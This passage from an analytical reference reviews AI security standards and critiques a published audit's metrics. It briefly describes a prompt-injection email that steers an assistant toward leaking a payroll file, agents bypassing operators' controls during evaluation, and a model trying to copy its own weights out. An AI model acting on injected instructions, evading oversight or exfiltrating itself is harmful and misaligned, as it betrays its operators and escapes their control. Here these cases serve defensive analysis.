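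The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January. It shows eleven sample controls and names nearly fifty more that the overlay might include. NIST plans to tag each control with the attacks it addresses, using identifiers from its own taxonomy. The tags would help a company see why it is adopting a control, which the AI RMF rarely makes clear.

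The sample for control AC-06 illustrates the adaptation. The control covers least privilege, which means giving everyone only the access they need, and the outline applies it to "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains a model. In many companies, a pipeline can read every dataset and overwrite every model because that is convenient for engineers, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can do the same.

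However, most of the AI-specific material is in explanatory text. For ten of the eleven sample controls, NIST marks only the "discussion" as tailored to AI. For the other, vulnerability scanning, it also marks a parameter, which is a value that each organisation chooses. It marks no changes to the requirements themselves. Assessors check requirements, so a company could satisfy them on AC-06 while paying little attention to the passage about models and pipelines.

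The outline's two example systems also show how hard it is to choose controls for a whole category of AI. One predicts machinery failures from sensor readings, and the other screens job applicants from their résumés. One control under consideration restricts inputs to trusted sources. That could work for the sensors, but the recruitment system has to read documents from strangers. The company also updates that system with the results of interviews and hires, so an applicant's résumé might influence how the model treats later applicants. The company can check the format of each file but cannot reasonably limit applications to people it trusts.

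NIST assumes that organisations already have a security programme and have implemented its "moderate" baseline of controls, and it has asked reviewers whether this assumption is right. It seems reasonable for a hospital with a security department. But a start-up with eight employees and one valuable model may have implemented almost none of the baseline, in which case the overlay would build on controls that the company doesn't have.

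NIST intended to publish the first two volumes as drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. The project page, updated on 20 October, had nothing newer than the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The overlays will still be optional, since NIST lets organisations pick from them as freely as from the AI RMF Playbook.

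### Agents and prompt injection

NIST's newest work on AI security began in January 2026, when it asked companies and researchers how attackers threaten agents and what might help. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. Respondents also broadly agreed that basic cybersecurity practices still matter but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

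These answers are useful evidence of demand, but they aren't provisions. The same is true of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme to support industry standards, open protocols and research. Its guidelines will be voluntary.

NIST has come closest to specific controls for agents in a blog post of 27 October 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles for deciding which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A human should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should leave a record it cannot alter.

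Prompt injection is one of the threats these principles address. For example, an assistant might read an email with a hidden instruction to send the company's payroll file to a stranger. Many defences try to stop the model from following the instruction, but they sometimes fail. Under the new principles, a separate system controls what the assistant may do, using fixed rules that the email cannot change. If the assistant has no permission to open the payroll file, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

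Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because the attacker lacks the authority to do something and tricks a program that has it. Limiting the program's authority is a good response, but it helps less when the task needs broad access. An assistant that handles payroll queries, for example, has to open the payroll file. The company could require approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company, but it would lose some of the time it hoped to save. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

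In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These include shutting down the behaviour and confirming containment before an agent resumes work, which is more specific than the AI RMF's subcategory on deactivating systems.

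### Binding duties in the EU

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes security a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks".

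This is the strongest legal language on attacks in the texts considered so far, but it is no more technically detailed than the Generative AI Profile. The article requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and sets no threshold. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity. They must keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect to check their reasoning, but customers and rejected applicants generally can't do the same.

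A harmonised standard could make the duty more precise, giving providers a detailed text to work towards so they don't have to guess what a regulator will find appropriate. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. If the European Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. EN 304 223 deals with much the same subject and is already available, but it lacks this legal effect.

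Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 gives the standards organisations more time. It also means that Article 15 has not yet been applied, and nobody knows how strictly authorities will interpret "appropriate".

The Act places a different duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted in a process run by the Commission, gives providers one way to show that they meet this duty. As with the ICO toolkit, using the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must still comply with Article 55 by other means.

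The code's narrow security commitment deals mainly with unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release and theft, because the drafters were worried about what someone could do with a dangerous model after taking it. The code does not apply at all to a bank with a small fraud detector.

### Changes to the attack table

The table below uses the same coverage scale, from a bare mention (1) to a test (4). The second column shows the highest grade among the general frameworks. NIST's outline covers only predictive AI and is incomplete, so its grades could change.

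| Attack | General frameworks | UK code and EN 304 223 | NIST overlay outline (draft) | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2 | 2 (design to withstand attacks) | Unclear | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 3 (records of public data) | 3 (trusted inputs) | 2 |
| Extraction | 3 | 3 (rate limits) | Unclear | Only as a "confidentiality attack" |
| Weight theft | 2 | 2 (proportionate protection) | 3 (preventing exfiltration) | Not named |
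| Privacy inference | 3 | 2 (threat modelling) | 3 (differential privacy) | Only as a "confidentiality attack" |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 1 (introduction) | Outside its scope | Not named |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3 (hashes) | 3 (component authenticity) | 2 (pre-trained components) |

Security-specific guidance improves coverage most clearly for data poisoning and weight theft, where the earlier documents assigned tasks but specified no control. The improvement for weight theft appears only in a draft. Evasion still scores 2 because the texts require resistance or testing without specifying a safeguard, which is understandable given how often researchers break new defences.

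The UK code gets a surprisingly low grade for prompt injection. In the introduction, the government cites prompt injection as a reason for having the code, but the provisions address it mainly through general language about adversarial attacks. A generous reading of that language could raise the grade to 2. The NIST principles for agents would arguably earn a 3 because they specify limits on access, though they appear in a blog post, which is an unusual place to look for a control.

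No document reaches 4. Guidance written for security specialists includes more controls, but none of it sets a pass mark for any attack in the table.

### Weight theft

Weight theft is a useful test of these documents because, unlike evasion, it resembles problems that security teams already know how to handle.

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might steal them. A company might keep its weights on a server that forty engineers can reach and log every access. The log could deter a curious employee who expects to be caught. It would do much less against a criminal group that has stolen an engineer's password, and very little against an intelligence service that can bribe the administrator who maintains the log. A provision that doesn't specify the attacker leaves the company free to prepare only for the curious employee.

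| Document | Main request on weights | Attacker to resist | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and EN 304 223 | "Proportionate" protection of confidential weights | Not specified | Whether protections exist, with the company's cooperation |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Protection of stored data as a general outcome | Not specified | Little without further criteria |
| NIST overlay outline (draft) | Least privilege, prevention of exfiltration | Not specified | Access rights and results of exfiltration tests |
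| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Registry of copies, encryption, access limits | The company defines them, within set minimum categories | The EU's AI Office can review the company's reports |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing specific | "Unauthorised third parties" | Authorities can inspect technical documentation |

The UK code calls for organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and review who can access their models. It also says developers shall put "proportionate" protections in place where weights could be confidential. An outsider with access to the company could confirm that the inventory exists and includes the weights. It is harder to judge whether the protections are proportionate, because the code doesn't say what they should be proportionate to. The company might consider the cost of training a replacement, while the public would care more about what a thief could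 do with the model.

NIST's outline contains a more testable control, SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration. Under this control in the SP 800-53 catalogue, the organisation prevents information from leaving without permission and conducts exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. A tester could place a dummy file the size of the model on the model's server and try to get it out. An assessor could then ask for the date and result of the test.

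This control comes closer than anything else in these documents to the fourth step for weight theft, but it doesn't specify who the tester should imitate or what happens after a failure. One afternoon's attempt by a junior analyst each year would count as a test. The outline doesn't mark the test frequency as a value NIST will recommend, so companies will probably choose their own.

The first overlay is for companies that use and fine-tune predictive models, but the organisations with the most to lose are the AI developers who hold the weights of the largest models. The volume for developers comes later in the series, and NIST (2025) described the resources that would link its controls to developers' practices as "pending". The assumption of moderate impact may not suit these developers either. NIST defines a moderate-impact breach as one with serious consequences and a high-impact breach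 as one with severe or catastrophic consequences. The higher category seems more appropriate for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The EU code is the only document in the table that requires a company to specify which potential thieves its protections should stop. A signatory does this by setting a "Security Goal", which must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Hostile governments are not explicitly listed, so a company could try to argue that it doesn't expect an attack from one. That would be difficult for a developer of one of the world's most capable models to argue, but under the code it would be up to the AI Office to object.

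The code then lists safeguards. The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and receives an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. It also protects against insider threats, which under the code include an AI model that tries to copy itself out. A company can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible because security technology changes, but it makes compliance harder to check, since the AI Office has to judge whether the substitute is as good, relying partly on the company's own description.

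A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption makes sense for preventing misuse by the public, but the owner of a stolen model still loses a commercial asset, and customers can be harmed if the weights help an attacker plan evasion attacks or recover training data.

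Article 15 contributes least on weight theft. It refers to outsiders who alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and copying the weights alters none of these. Its reference to confidentiality attacks could be read to include weight theft, but it appears in a list of AI-specific vulnerabilities, and a stolen file is an ordinary security failure. The hospital's high-risk system could therefore have binding protection against poisoned data but only uncertain protection against model theft.

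Under a provision at the fourth step, a hired team might start with an ordinary engineer's account and spend thirty days trying to remove a marked copy of the weights. (The thirty-day figure is again invented.) The company would fail the test if the complete copy left its network. If the company worried that publishing the results would help real attackers, an independent auditor could read the full report and tell customers only which kind of attacker the team imitated and whether it succeeded.

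## Line-by-line audits by expert reviewers

The grades in the coverage tables reflect one reader's interpretation, and another reader might grade some passages differently. An audit by several experts can reduce this problem. Each expert reads the document alone, line by line, and notes every passage that could weaken security. The experts then compare notes, which shows how often they agree.

### Audits of ordinary security standards

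Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues used this method in *Compliance Cautions* (2020) to audit three non-AI US security standards. IRS Publication 1075 protects federal tax data, PCI DSS protects credit-card data, and NERC CIP 007-6 protects the computer systems behind the power grid. Six researchers looked for "security concerns", meaning any control or policy that can lead to "sub-optimal security conditions when implemented as written". They assumed an organisation follows the standard perfectly and does nothing more.

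The reviewers found 148 concerns: 81 in the tax standard, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. For example, the tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before using it to restore a system after an attack, so they could follow the standard exactly and reinstall the attacker's software. It also required people to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks.

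Such faults matter more when people apply the standards literally. All four compliance experts who worked with Stevens and colleagues had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cyber command, where three auditors had gone through the tax standard this way in early 2018. If auditors check an organisation against each line, a faulty line can easily lead to a flaw in the organisation's security, so it makes sense for researchers to read the lines just as literally.

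The experts also reviewed 49 of the 148 concerns. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Almost all the confirmations were for the tax and card standards. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write several standards in the same series, confirmed only one of the nine concerns he reviewed and called seven plausible. He explained that other documents in the series reduced some of the risks. An audit of a single document can therefore exaggerate the danger to an organisation that also follows the others.

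Line-by-line audits can improve the standards they examine. The card standard applied only to the part of a company's network that held card data, so an attacker could break into a neighbouring part and try to move across. Stevens and colleagues reported this to the standard's working group, which extended the next version to the whole network.

### The audit of the AI frameworks

Madhavan and colleagues, in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), adapted the method to NIST's guidance, ALTAI and the ICO toolkit. The work ran from May 2023 to May 2024. Five researchers who did not write the paper audited the documents, and four other experts reviewed some of the findings.

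A concern in this audit is "any recommendation or policy that, if implemented as written, could compromise security measures", which might lead to unauthorised access or expose sensitive data. For each concern, the researcher recorded the section, the exact phrase and the problem with it. The group discarded a concern unless its members all agreed on it, which makes the list more cautious than it would be if a single reviewer could add to it.

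Madhavan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that reviewers sometimes agree by luck:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how often the reviewers disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how often they would have disagreed by chance. Suppose two reviewers each flag 30 provisions out of 100. If they chose at random, they would disagree on about 42. If they actually disagree on 4, alpha is about 0.90. Researchers usually treat 0.8 or more as high agreement. The audit's values were 0.88 for NIST, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI.

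A high alpha shows that the reviewers were consistent, but they could still all be wrong in the same way. Alpha also depends on which judgements go into the calculation. In *How to Hack Compliance* (2020), a companion paper on their methods, Stevens and colleagues say they listed every control in the tax standard and recorded whether each researcher saw a concern in it, including cases where they disagreed. Madhavan and colleagues don't say whether their calculation included the concerns they discarded. If it didn't, their alphas would overstate how well the reviewers agreed when they worked alone.

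The four experts then classed each concern as confirmed, plausible or rejected. A concern was kept if at least three of the four agreed with it (the paper's 75% rule). Madhavan and colleagues don't say whether "plausible" counted as agreement. This could make a big difference, because an expert who calls a concern plausible has never seen it cause trouble.

The experts also had little time to see the NIST guidance in use, because NIST had published the AI RMF only four months before the new audit began. Stevens and colleagues, by contrast, had required at least two years' experience with the relevant standard.

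To save the experts' time, Madhavan and colleagues showed them only some of the concerns, prioritizing the most serious. They don't say how many they showed, but the survey took 64.8 minutes on average. Experts in the earlier study needed about five minutes per concern. At that pace, each new expert would have reviewed about 13 concerns, or about 40 if they completed a separate survey of that length for each framework. Even 40 would be less than a third of the total.

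After this review, Madhavan and colleagues excluded twelve concerns: nine about NIST's guidance, two about the ICO toolkit and one about ALTAI. If the experts saw about 40 concerns, they rejected a much larger share than the 3 out of 49 in the earlier study. It is also unclear whether the published totals leave out these twelve. The ICO total appears to include the researchers' concern that advice to consult a data protection officer was unenforceable, even though they accepted, after talking to the experts, that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting each consultation.

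The researchers also rated how likely each concern was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Stevens and colleagues had compared their own ratings with their experts' and found that they judged problems in the tax and grid standards to be more likely than the experts did. Madhavan and colleagues asked their experts for the same ratings but report no comparison, even though the paper's four metrics and headline percentages depend on the ratings.

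### The 136 concerns

Madhavan and colleagues report 136 concerns and sort them by root cause. One of their tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI, but their text and root-cause counts show that NIST's total is 78.

| Root cause | Meaning | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | Lacks instructions that secure implementation needs | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
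| Ambiguous specification | Readers could interpret it in different ways | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability | Could lead to a breach or expose sensitive data | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce it as written | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 78 | 30 | 28 | 136 |

The reviewers objected that NIST recommends "regular tracking" of how people and AI systems work together without specifying how often or by what method. They also objected that NIST doesn't define when a system exceeds an organisation's risk tolerance. They found no clear rules for protecting data broken down by sensitive attributes, such as a file of customers' ethnicities that a bank might create to check its lending model for bias.

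The reviewers criticised the ICO toolkit for suggesting, but not requiring, that organisations map how data moves through a system. An organisation that skips this step may not know where its personal data is, which makes the data harder to protect. They also thought the toolkit was too vague in calling for "appropriate" technical measures against bias and for information that is "easily accessible and easy to understand".

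ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection without defining the term. The reviewers also found that it lacks a consistently applied definition of fairness and leaves the boundaries of human-AI interaction unclear, so users may not know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

More than two-thirds of the reviewers' concerns (93 of 136) are about missing detail, either under-defined processes or ambiguous specifications. This fits the coverage tables, where the general frameworks often assign work on an attack but rarely specify a control for it.

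A vague provision is less harmful than a bad one. Following the tax standard's password rule may leave an organisation less secure than ignoring it, while following a vague provision about data protection may help little but usually does no harm. Most of the 136 concerns are therefore about ways a framework could do more for security, and only some are about guidance that would do damage if followed.

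### Concerns without an attacker

Many of the published examples are about fairness, transparency or consultation. A bank could define fairness precisely, explain its fraud detector clearly and consult its data protection officer regularly, and an attacker could still poison the detector's training data.

Madhavan and colleagues could reply that poor management also weakens security, and there is good evidence for this from the power industry. According to Stevens and colleagues, NERC sought a $10 million fine against Duke Energy for 127 security infractions and identified confusion over responsibilities as a key problem. So an unclear process for reporting faults in a supplier's model could reasonably count as a security concern, though it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from a customer notice that is difficult to read.

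The paper's real-world cases have the same problem. In their chapters on the three frameworks, Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the risks with fifteen named or documented cases. Only two involve people exploiting how an AI model learns or responds: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce offensive messages in 2016, and research on altered images that get past content filters. Four are about ordinary cybersecurity, such as the theft of records from the health insurer Anthem. The other nine, including Amazon's biased recruiting tool and the algorithm the UK used to predict exam grades in 2020, don't involve an attacker.

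None of the fifteen cases shows an organisation that followed one of the frameworks and suffered an attack as a result. Several happened before any of the frameworks existed. Stevens and colleagues give a more relevant example. Auditors certified that the retailer Target met the card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. This shows that a certified company can still be vulnerable, though it doesn't prove that the standard caused the breach.

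Some of the illustrations are also only loosely connected to the provision. The paper illustrates the missing data map in the ICO toolkit with a severe flaw in MLflow, a program that developers use to manage models. The flaw let attackers write files to places they shouldn't have been able to reach. A company with a complete map of its data could still have been running the faulty version, because the fix was to install a software update, which data mapping doesn't involve.

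The experts' advice also focuses on ordinary security. One recommends standard encryption for data in storage and in transit, and another recommends strict access controls and continuous monitoring. These measures would help against weight theft but do little against extraction.

### Attacks that the frameworks leave out

Reviewers have to record the phrase that causes each concern they log. This works well for flawed passages. They can also log an omission if it is close to something in the text, as when the grid standard covered software updates but didn't require a test before installation. An attack that the document never mentions, such as prompt injection in ALTAI, would be harder to log because there is no phrase to record.

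Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not account for false negatives", meaning concerns that the reviewers missed. In the earlier study, the experienced reviewers all missed a problem raised by the expert on the grid standard, who pointed out that smaller power stations have to meet fewer requirements and that attackers could use public information to find them. He could add it because he knew the industry, but the study had no systematic way to look for other gaps.

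For the same reason, the number of concerns is a poor way to rank the frameworks. NIST's total of 78 is nearly three times ALTAI's 28, but NIST's guidance also covers more ground, which gives reviewers more to criticise. If NIST replaced all of it with the sentence "Keep AI systems secure", the reviewers would probably log only one or two concerns, even though the new text would be almost useless.

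The reviewers started with the documents, not with a list of attacks to search for in each one, so their results can't establish how many attacks the frameworks leave out.

### Which NIST text they audited

Madhavan and colleagues usually refer to the NIST document as the AI RMF 1.0, but their results table calls it the "NIST AI RMF 1.0 Playbook". Several of the passages they criticise are in the Playbook, including "regular tracking" in the suggestions for MANAGE 2.2 and advice to document the use of "transparency tools" in those for GOVERN 1.4. It is therefore safer to treat the 78 concerns as a judgement on the Playbook than on the framework.

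This matters because the reviewers assumed flawless implementation, but nobody is supposed to implement the whole Playbook, which NIST describes as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". The experts in the earlier study confirmed that people sometimes use documents in unintended ways, but those experts worked with mandatory standards. Stevens and colleagues think checklist use is probably inevitable when the penalties are large and there is little reward for doing more than the minimum. The maximum fine under the grid standard was $1 million a day.

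NIST can't fine a company for ignoring the Playbook. The European Commission, on its page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), presents ALTAI as a tool to support developers and deployers. Madhavan and colleagues are mistaken when they say it comes with "strict measures for non-compliance, including fines". A customer could still turn any of these documents into a checklist by writing it into a contract, so the literal reading isn't unreasonable, but there is less evidence for it with voluntary guidance than with mandatory standards.

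A line can also seem vaguer on its own than in context. The reviewers complained that NIST doesn't define when a system exceeds risk tolerance. NIST gives no number, but its suggestions for GOVERN 1.3 advise organisations to score each risk by combining its likelihood and impact, using the same scale for all their AI systems. An organisation that did this would have a better idea of when to withdraw a system. Stevens and colleagues discarded eleven possible concerns about the tax standard after finding the missing details later in the document. Madhavan and colleagues don't report a similar check.

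The audit also predates some of NIST's current guidance, so it doesn't assess all of it. The reviewers finished in May 2024, and NIST released the Generative AI Profile that July. The 78 concerns therefore don't reflect the profile's suggestions on prompt injection, model extraction and stolen weights, which are NIST's most detailed suggestions about attacks.

### The quoted statements

In an appendix, Madhavan and colleagues list "problematic statements" from the three frameworks. They put fourteen in quotation marks, five each for NIST and ALTAI and four for the ICO toolkit. The five for NIST are "Use privacy-enhancing technologies", "Maintain data integrity", "Ensure system resilience", "Monitor third-party vendors" and "Archive all system updates".

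None of the five statements appears in the current web edition of the *Manage* section of NIST's Playbook, or in the entries for GOVERN 1.1 to 1.6 in the *Govern* section. They could come from another part of the Playbook or from an earlier edition, but they read more like summaries than quotations. The five statements for ALTAI are also doubtful, because all of them are instructions, such as "Audit AI systems periodically", whereas ALTAI consists mainly of questions.

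NIST's actual wording is sometimes more specific than the appendix's account of it. According to the appendix, NIST recommends privacy-enhancing technologies without naming any, but the suggestions for MANAGE 2.2 include differential privacy. The appendix also includes the criticism that NIST offers no clear techniques for monitoring vendors, but NIST's suggestions for MANAGE 3.1 list warning signs in a supplier's system, including irregular software releases and sparse documentation.

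For system updates, the closest passage seems to be a suggestion under MANAGE 4.3 to keep a database of changes that records the reason for each change and how the organisation made, tested and deployed it. NIST doesn't say how long to keep these records, so part of the criticism still applies. But the phrase "Archive all system updates" leaves out the detail that NIST does give.

The statements in the appendix are best treated as paraphrases until someone checks them against the originals. The phrases in the paper's main text are more reliable, since several of them, including "regular tracking", appear in the Playbook. Madhavan and colleagues also link to a spreadsheet of all their findings, which is a better starting point for checking a particular concern.

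### What the authors claim

Madhavan and colleagues object to organisations relying on these frameworks for security, which is "a peripheral concern" in them. They don't say that the frameworks fail at their own purposes, and they accept that the ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's rights and that ALTAI is about trustworthy AI in general.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the reviewers judged the frameworks by the wrong standard. A hospital that uses ALTAI as its only guide to securing a diagnostic model needs to know that ALTAI doesn't specify which safeguards to install. Similarly, a company that completes the ICO's toolkit could still have its model stolen, however well-intentioned the toolkit is.

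However, the defence makes some of the 136 concerns harder to justify. If the purpose is to warn organisations that use the frameworks for security, the reviewers should have focused on passages that affect security. A vague line about bias, for example, may be a good reason to improve the ICO toolkit, but it doesn't make the toolkit less useful for stopping attacks.

The defence also depends on how many organisations use the frameworks this way, and on whether they use anything else. Madhavan and colleagues cite other work for the claim that many do use them this way. They also acknowledge that they audited each document in isolation, while real organisations combine several sets of controls. A hospital that uses ALTAI alongside a full security programme would face fewer of the problems that the reviewers found. The reviewers studied only the documents, so they can't show how many hospitals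 have such a programme and how many rely on ALTAI alone.

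## What the audit's percentages measure

The audit's best-known results are three percentages. In the abstract of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues write that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks" and that 80% of the high-risk concerns about the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. The matching figure for ALTAI is 75%. The 69.23% is the share of the reviewers' own concerns about NIST's text that they rated as serious, not the share of known attacks on AI that the guidance leaves out.

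The formulas, counts and reported values below come from Madhavan and colleagues. Anything marked "recalculated" is this reference's own arithmetic from their published counts.

### From ratings to risk scores

For each concern, the reviewers chose one of five levels of probability, from unlikely (1) to frequent (5), and one of four levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (4). Multiplying the two gives the risk score:

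risk score = probability × severity

If the reviewers thought a vague line about access to training data would occasionally (3) lead to a critical breach (3), the concern would score 9 out of 20.

The reviewers also used a matrix, adapted from a US Army risk-assessment method, to convert the same two ratings into one of four risk levels. The table shows the matrix level, with the recalculated risk score in brackets.

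| Severity | Unlikely (1) | Seldom (2) | Occasional (3) | Likely (4) | Frequent (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (4) | Medium (4) | High (8) | High (12) | Extremely high (16) | Extremely high (20) |
| Critical (3) | Low (3) | Medium (6) | High (9) | High (12) | Extremely high (15) |
| Moderate (2) | Low (2) | Low (4) | Medium (6) | Medium (8) | High (10) |
| Negligible (1) | Low (1) | Low (2) | Low (3) | Low (4) | Medium (5) |

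The scores look more exact than the judgements behind them. "Likely" means the reviewers expect something to happen several times, but Madhavan and colleagues don't specify a period or a number of organisations. One kind of breach might happen several times a year across the banking industry but never at a particular bank. The multiplication also counts a catastrophe as exactly four times as bad as a negligible fault, but losing all of a hospital's records could easily be thousands of times worse than a minor glitch. An unlikely catastrophe and a likely but negligible fault both score 4, although the matrix rates the catastrophe medium and the fault low.

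The Risk Severity Index is the mean risk score of all the concerns about a framework. The reported values are 10.54 for NIST, 10.10 for the ICO toolkit and 9.21 for ALTAI. Because the index is a mean, it measures how serious the average concern is and doesn't depend on how many there are. NIST's 78 concerns add up to about 822 points (recalculated). If NIST added ten slightly unclear passages scoring 2 each, its guidance would get a little worse, but the index would fall to 9.57. Madhavan and colleagues warn that ALTAI's lower index doesn't mean better security.

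### The compliance-security gap

The percentages in the abstract are values of the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage:

gap (%) = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

Madhavan and colleagues call the top number the "unaddressed" concerns, but they define it only by the risk rating, without checking whether the framework deals with the problem elsewhere. A medium concern is no more "addressed" than a high one, since in both cases the reviewers found a fault that NIST had not fixed. In that sense, all 78 concerns about NIST's guidance are unaddressed, and 69.23% of them are also serious.

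The wording that 80% of high-risk concerns are unresolved by the ICO toolkit is also misleading. The 80% is a share of all 30 concerns about the toolkit, including the medium ones, so it doesn't mean that the toolkit resolves the other 20% of high-risk concerns. The audit has no category for high-risk concerns that a framework has resolved, so the unresolved share of high-risk concerns would always be 100%.

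An attack that a framework leaves out affects the percentage only if a reviewer logged a concern about it. If the European Commission's expert group added a page on prompt injection to ALTAI and the reviewers found no fault with it, the gap would still be 75%.

The percentage can move in the wrong direction. The reported figure for NIST corresponds to 54 serious concerns and 24 less serious ones (recalculated). If NIST fixed all 24 less serious concerns, only serious ones would be left and the gap would rise to 100%. If it instead fixed nothing and added 30 trivial ambiguities, the gap would fall to 50%, and a company using the metric to compare these two hypothetical versions would choose the worse one.

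The metric is modestly useful within a single document. An editor at NIST who learns that most of the flagged passages are serious knows that rewording a handful of them won't be enough. The metric is much less useful for comparing documents, and it can't be used to estimate how many attacks a document covers.

### Why the published counts give lower percentages

Madhavan and colleagues also publish the number of concerns at each risk level. Percentages calculated from these counts should match the reported ones, but they are lower for all three frameworks.

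| | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| High | 30 | 16 | 17 |
| Medium | 26 | 11 | 10 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Gap from these counts (recalculated) | 49/78 = 62.8% | 19/30 = 63.3% | 17/28 = 60.7% |
| Gap as reported | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |
| Serious concerns implied by the reported gap (recalculated) | 54 | 24 | 21 |

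The NIST and ALTAI columns correct the paper's own table, which swaps their rows. The reported percentages support this correction, because 54 of 78 concerns is 69.23%, and no whole number of concerns out of 28 gives that percentage.

The reported percentages imply five more serious concerns for NIST, five more for the ICO toolkit and four more for ALTAI than the counts do. One possible cause is a conflict between two definitions of "high". A likely concern of moderate severity counts as medium in the matrix but as high in the written rule that accompanies the gap formula. The two definitions agree on the other 19 combinations of probability and severity. In effect, the written rule treats every concern with a risk score of 8 or more as serious, and the matrix does the same except for this one combination (recalculated).

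This would explain why all three reported percentages are too high, since the written rule can only add concerns to the serious group. But the spreadsheet that Madhavan and colleagues name as the source of their metrics has "v2" in its file name, so they may instead have taken the counts from one version of the data and the percentages from another. Anyone with the spreadsheet could test the first explanation by counting the concerns rated likely and moderate. If it is right, there should be five for NIST, five for the ICO toolkit and four for ALTAI.

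The discussion near the end of the paper gives another gap for NIST, 56.41%, or 44 of 78 concerns (recalculated). The paper's figures therefore imply three different counts of serious concerns for the same document, 44, 49 and 54. The discussion also contains scores of 8.50, 5.79 and 4.23 for two metrics that can't exceed 1 under the paper's formulas. These scores may be left over from an earlier method.

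Madhavan and colleagues revised *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* in July 2025 but left the swapped rows and the conflicting figures in place. The paper's public record lists that revision but no correction.

The discrepancy matters most for comparisons between frameworks. The ICO toolkit is almost 11 points worse than NIST's guidance in the reported percentages, but all three frameworks are within three points of each other when the percentages are calculated from the counts. With differences this small and so few concerns, a single rating can change the order. If the reviewers had rated one more ALTAI concern high instead of medium, ALTAI's gap would have risen from 60.7% to 64.3%, making it the highest of the three instead of the lowest (recalculated).

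### Root causes and "attack vectors"

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a framework's total risk that comes from one root cause, such as under-defined processes:

root-cause score = (sum of risk scores for that cause ÷ sum of all risk scores)

A score of 0.6 for under-defined processes would show an editor that 60% of the total risk came from missing instructions. But the paper's main results table gives only the average score across causes. Each concern has one root cause, so a framework's scores always add up to 1, and their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. NIST's guidance and the ICO toolkit have concerns in all four categories, so their averages are 0.25, while ALTAI has concerns in three, so its average is 0.33. These averages don't depend on how severe the concerns are.

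ALTAI's average of 0.33 is higher because the reviewers' final list contains no unenforceable controls. The experts had rejected one concern of that kind. Accepting it would have given ALTAI a fourth category and lowered its average to 0.25 (recalculated), so rejecting it made ALTAI's score look worse. Madhavan and colleagues interpret the 0.33 as evidence that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas, especially under-defined processes. They are right about the concentration, since 19 of the 28 concerns have that cause, but the 0.33 isn't evidence for it.

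The Attack Vector Potential Index combines the root-cause scores with the number of concerns in each category:

index = sum over all causes of (share of concerns × root-cause score)

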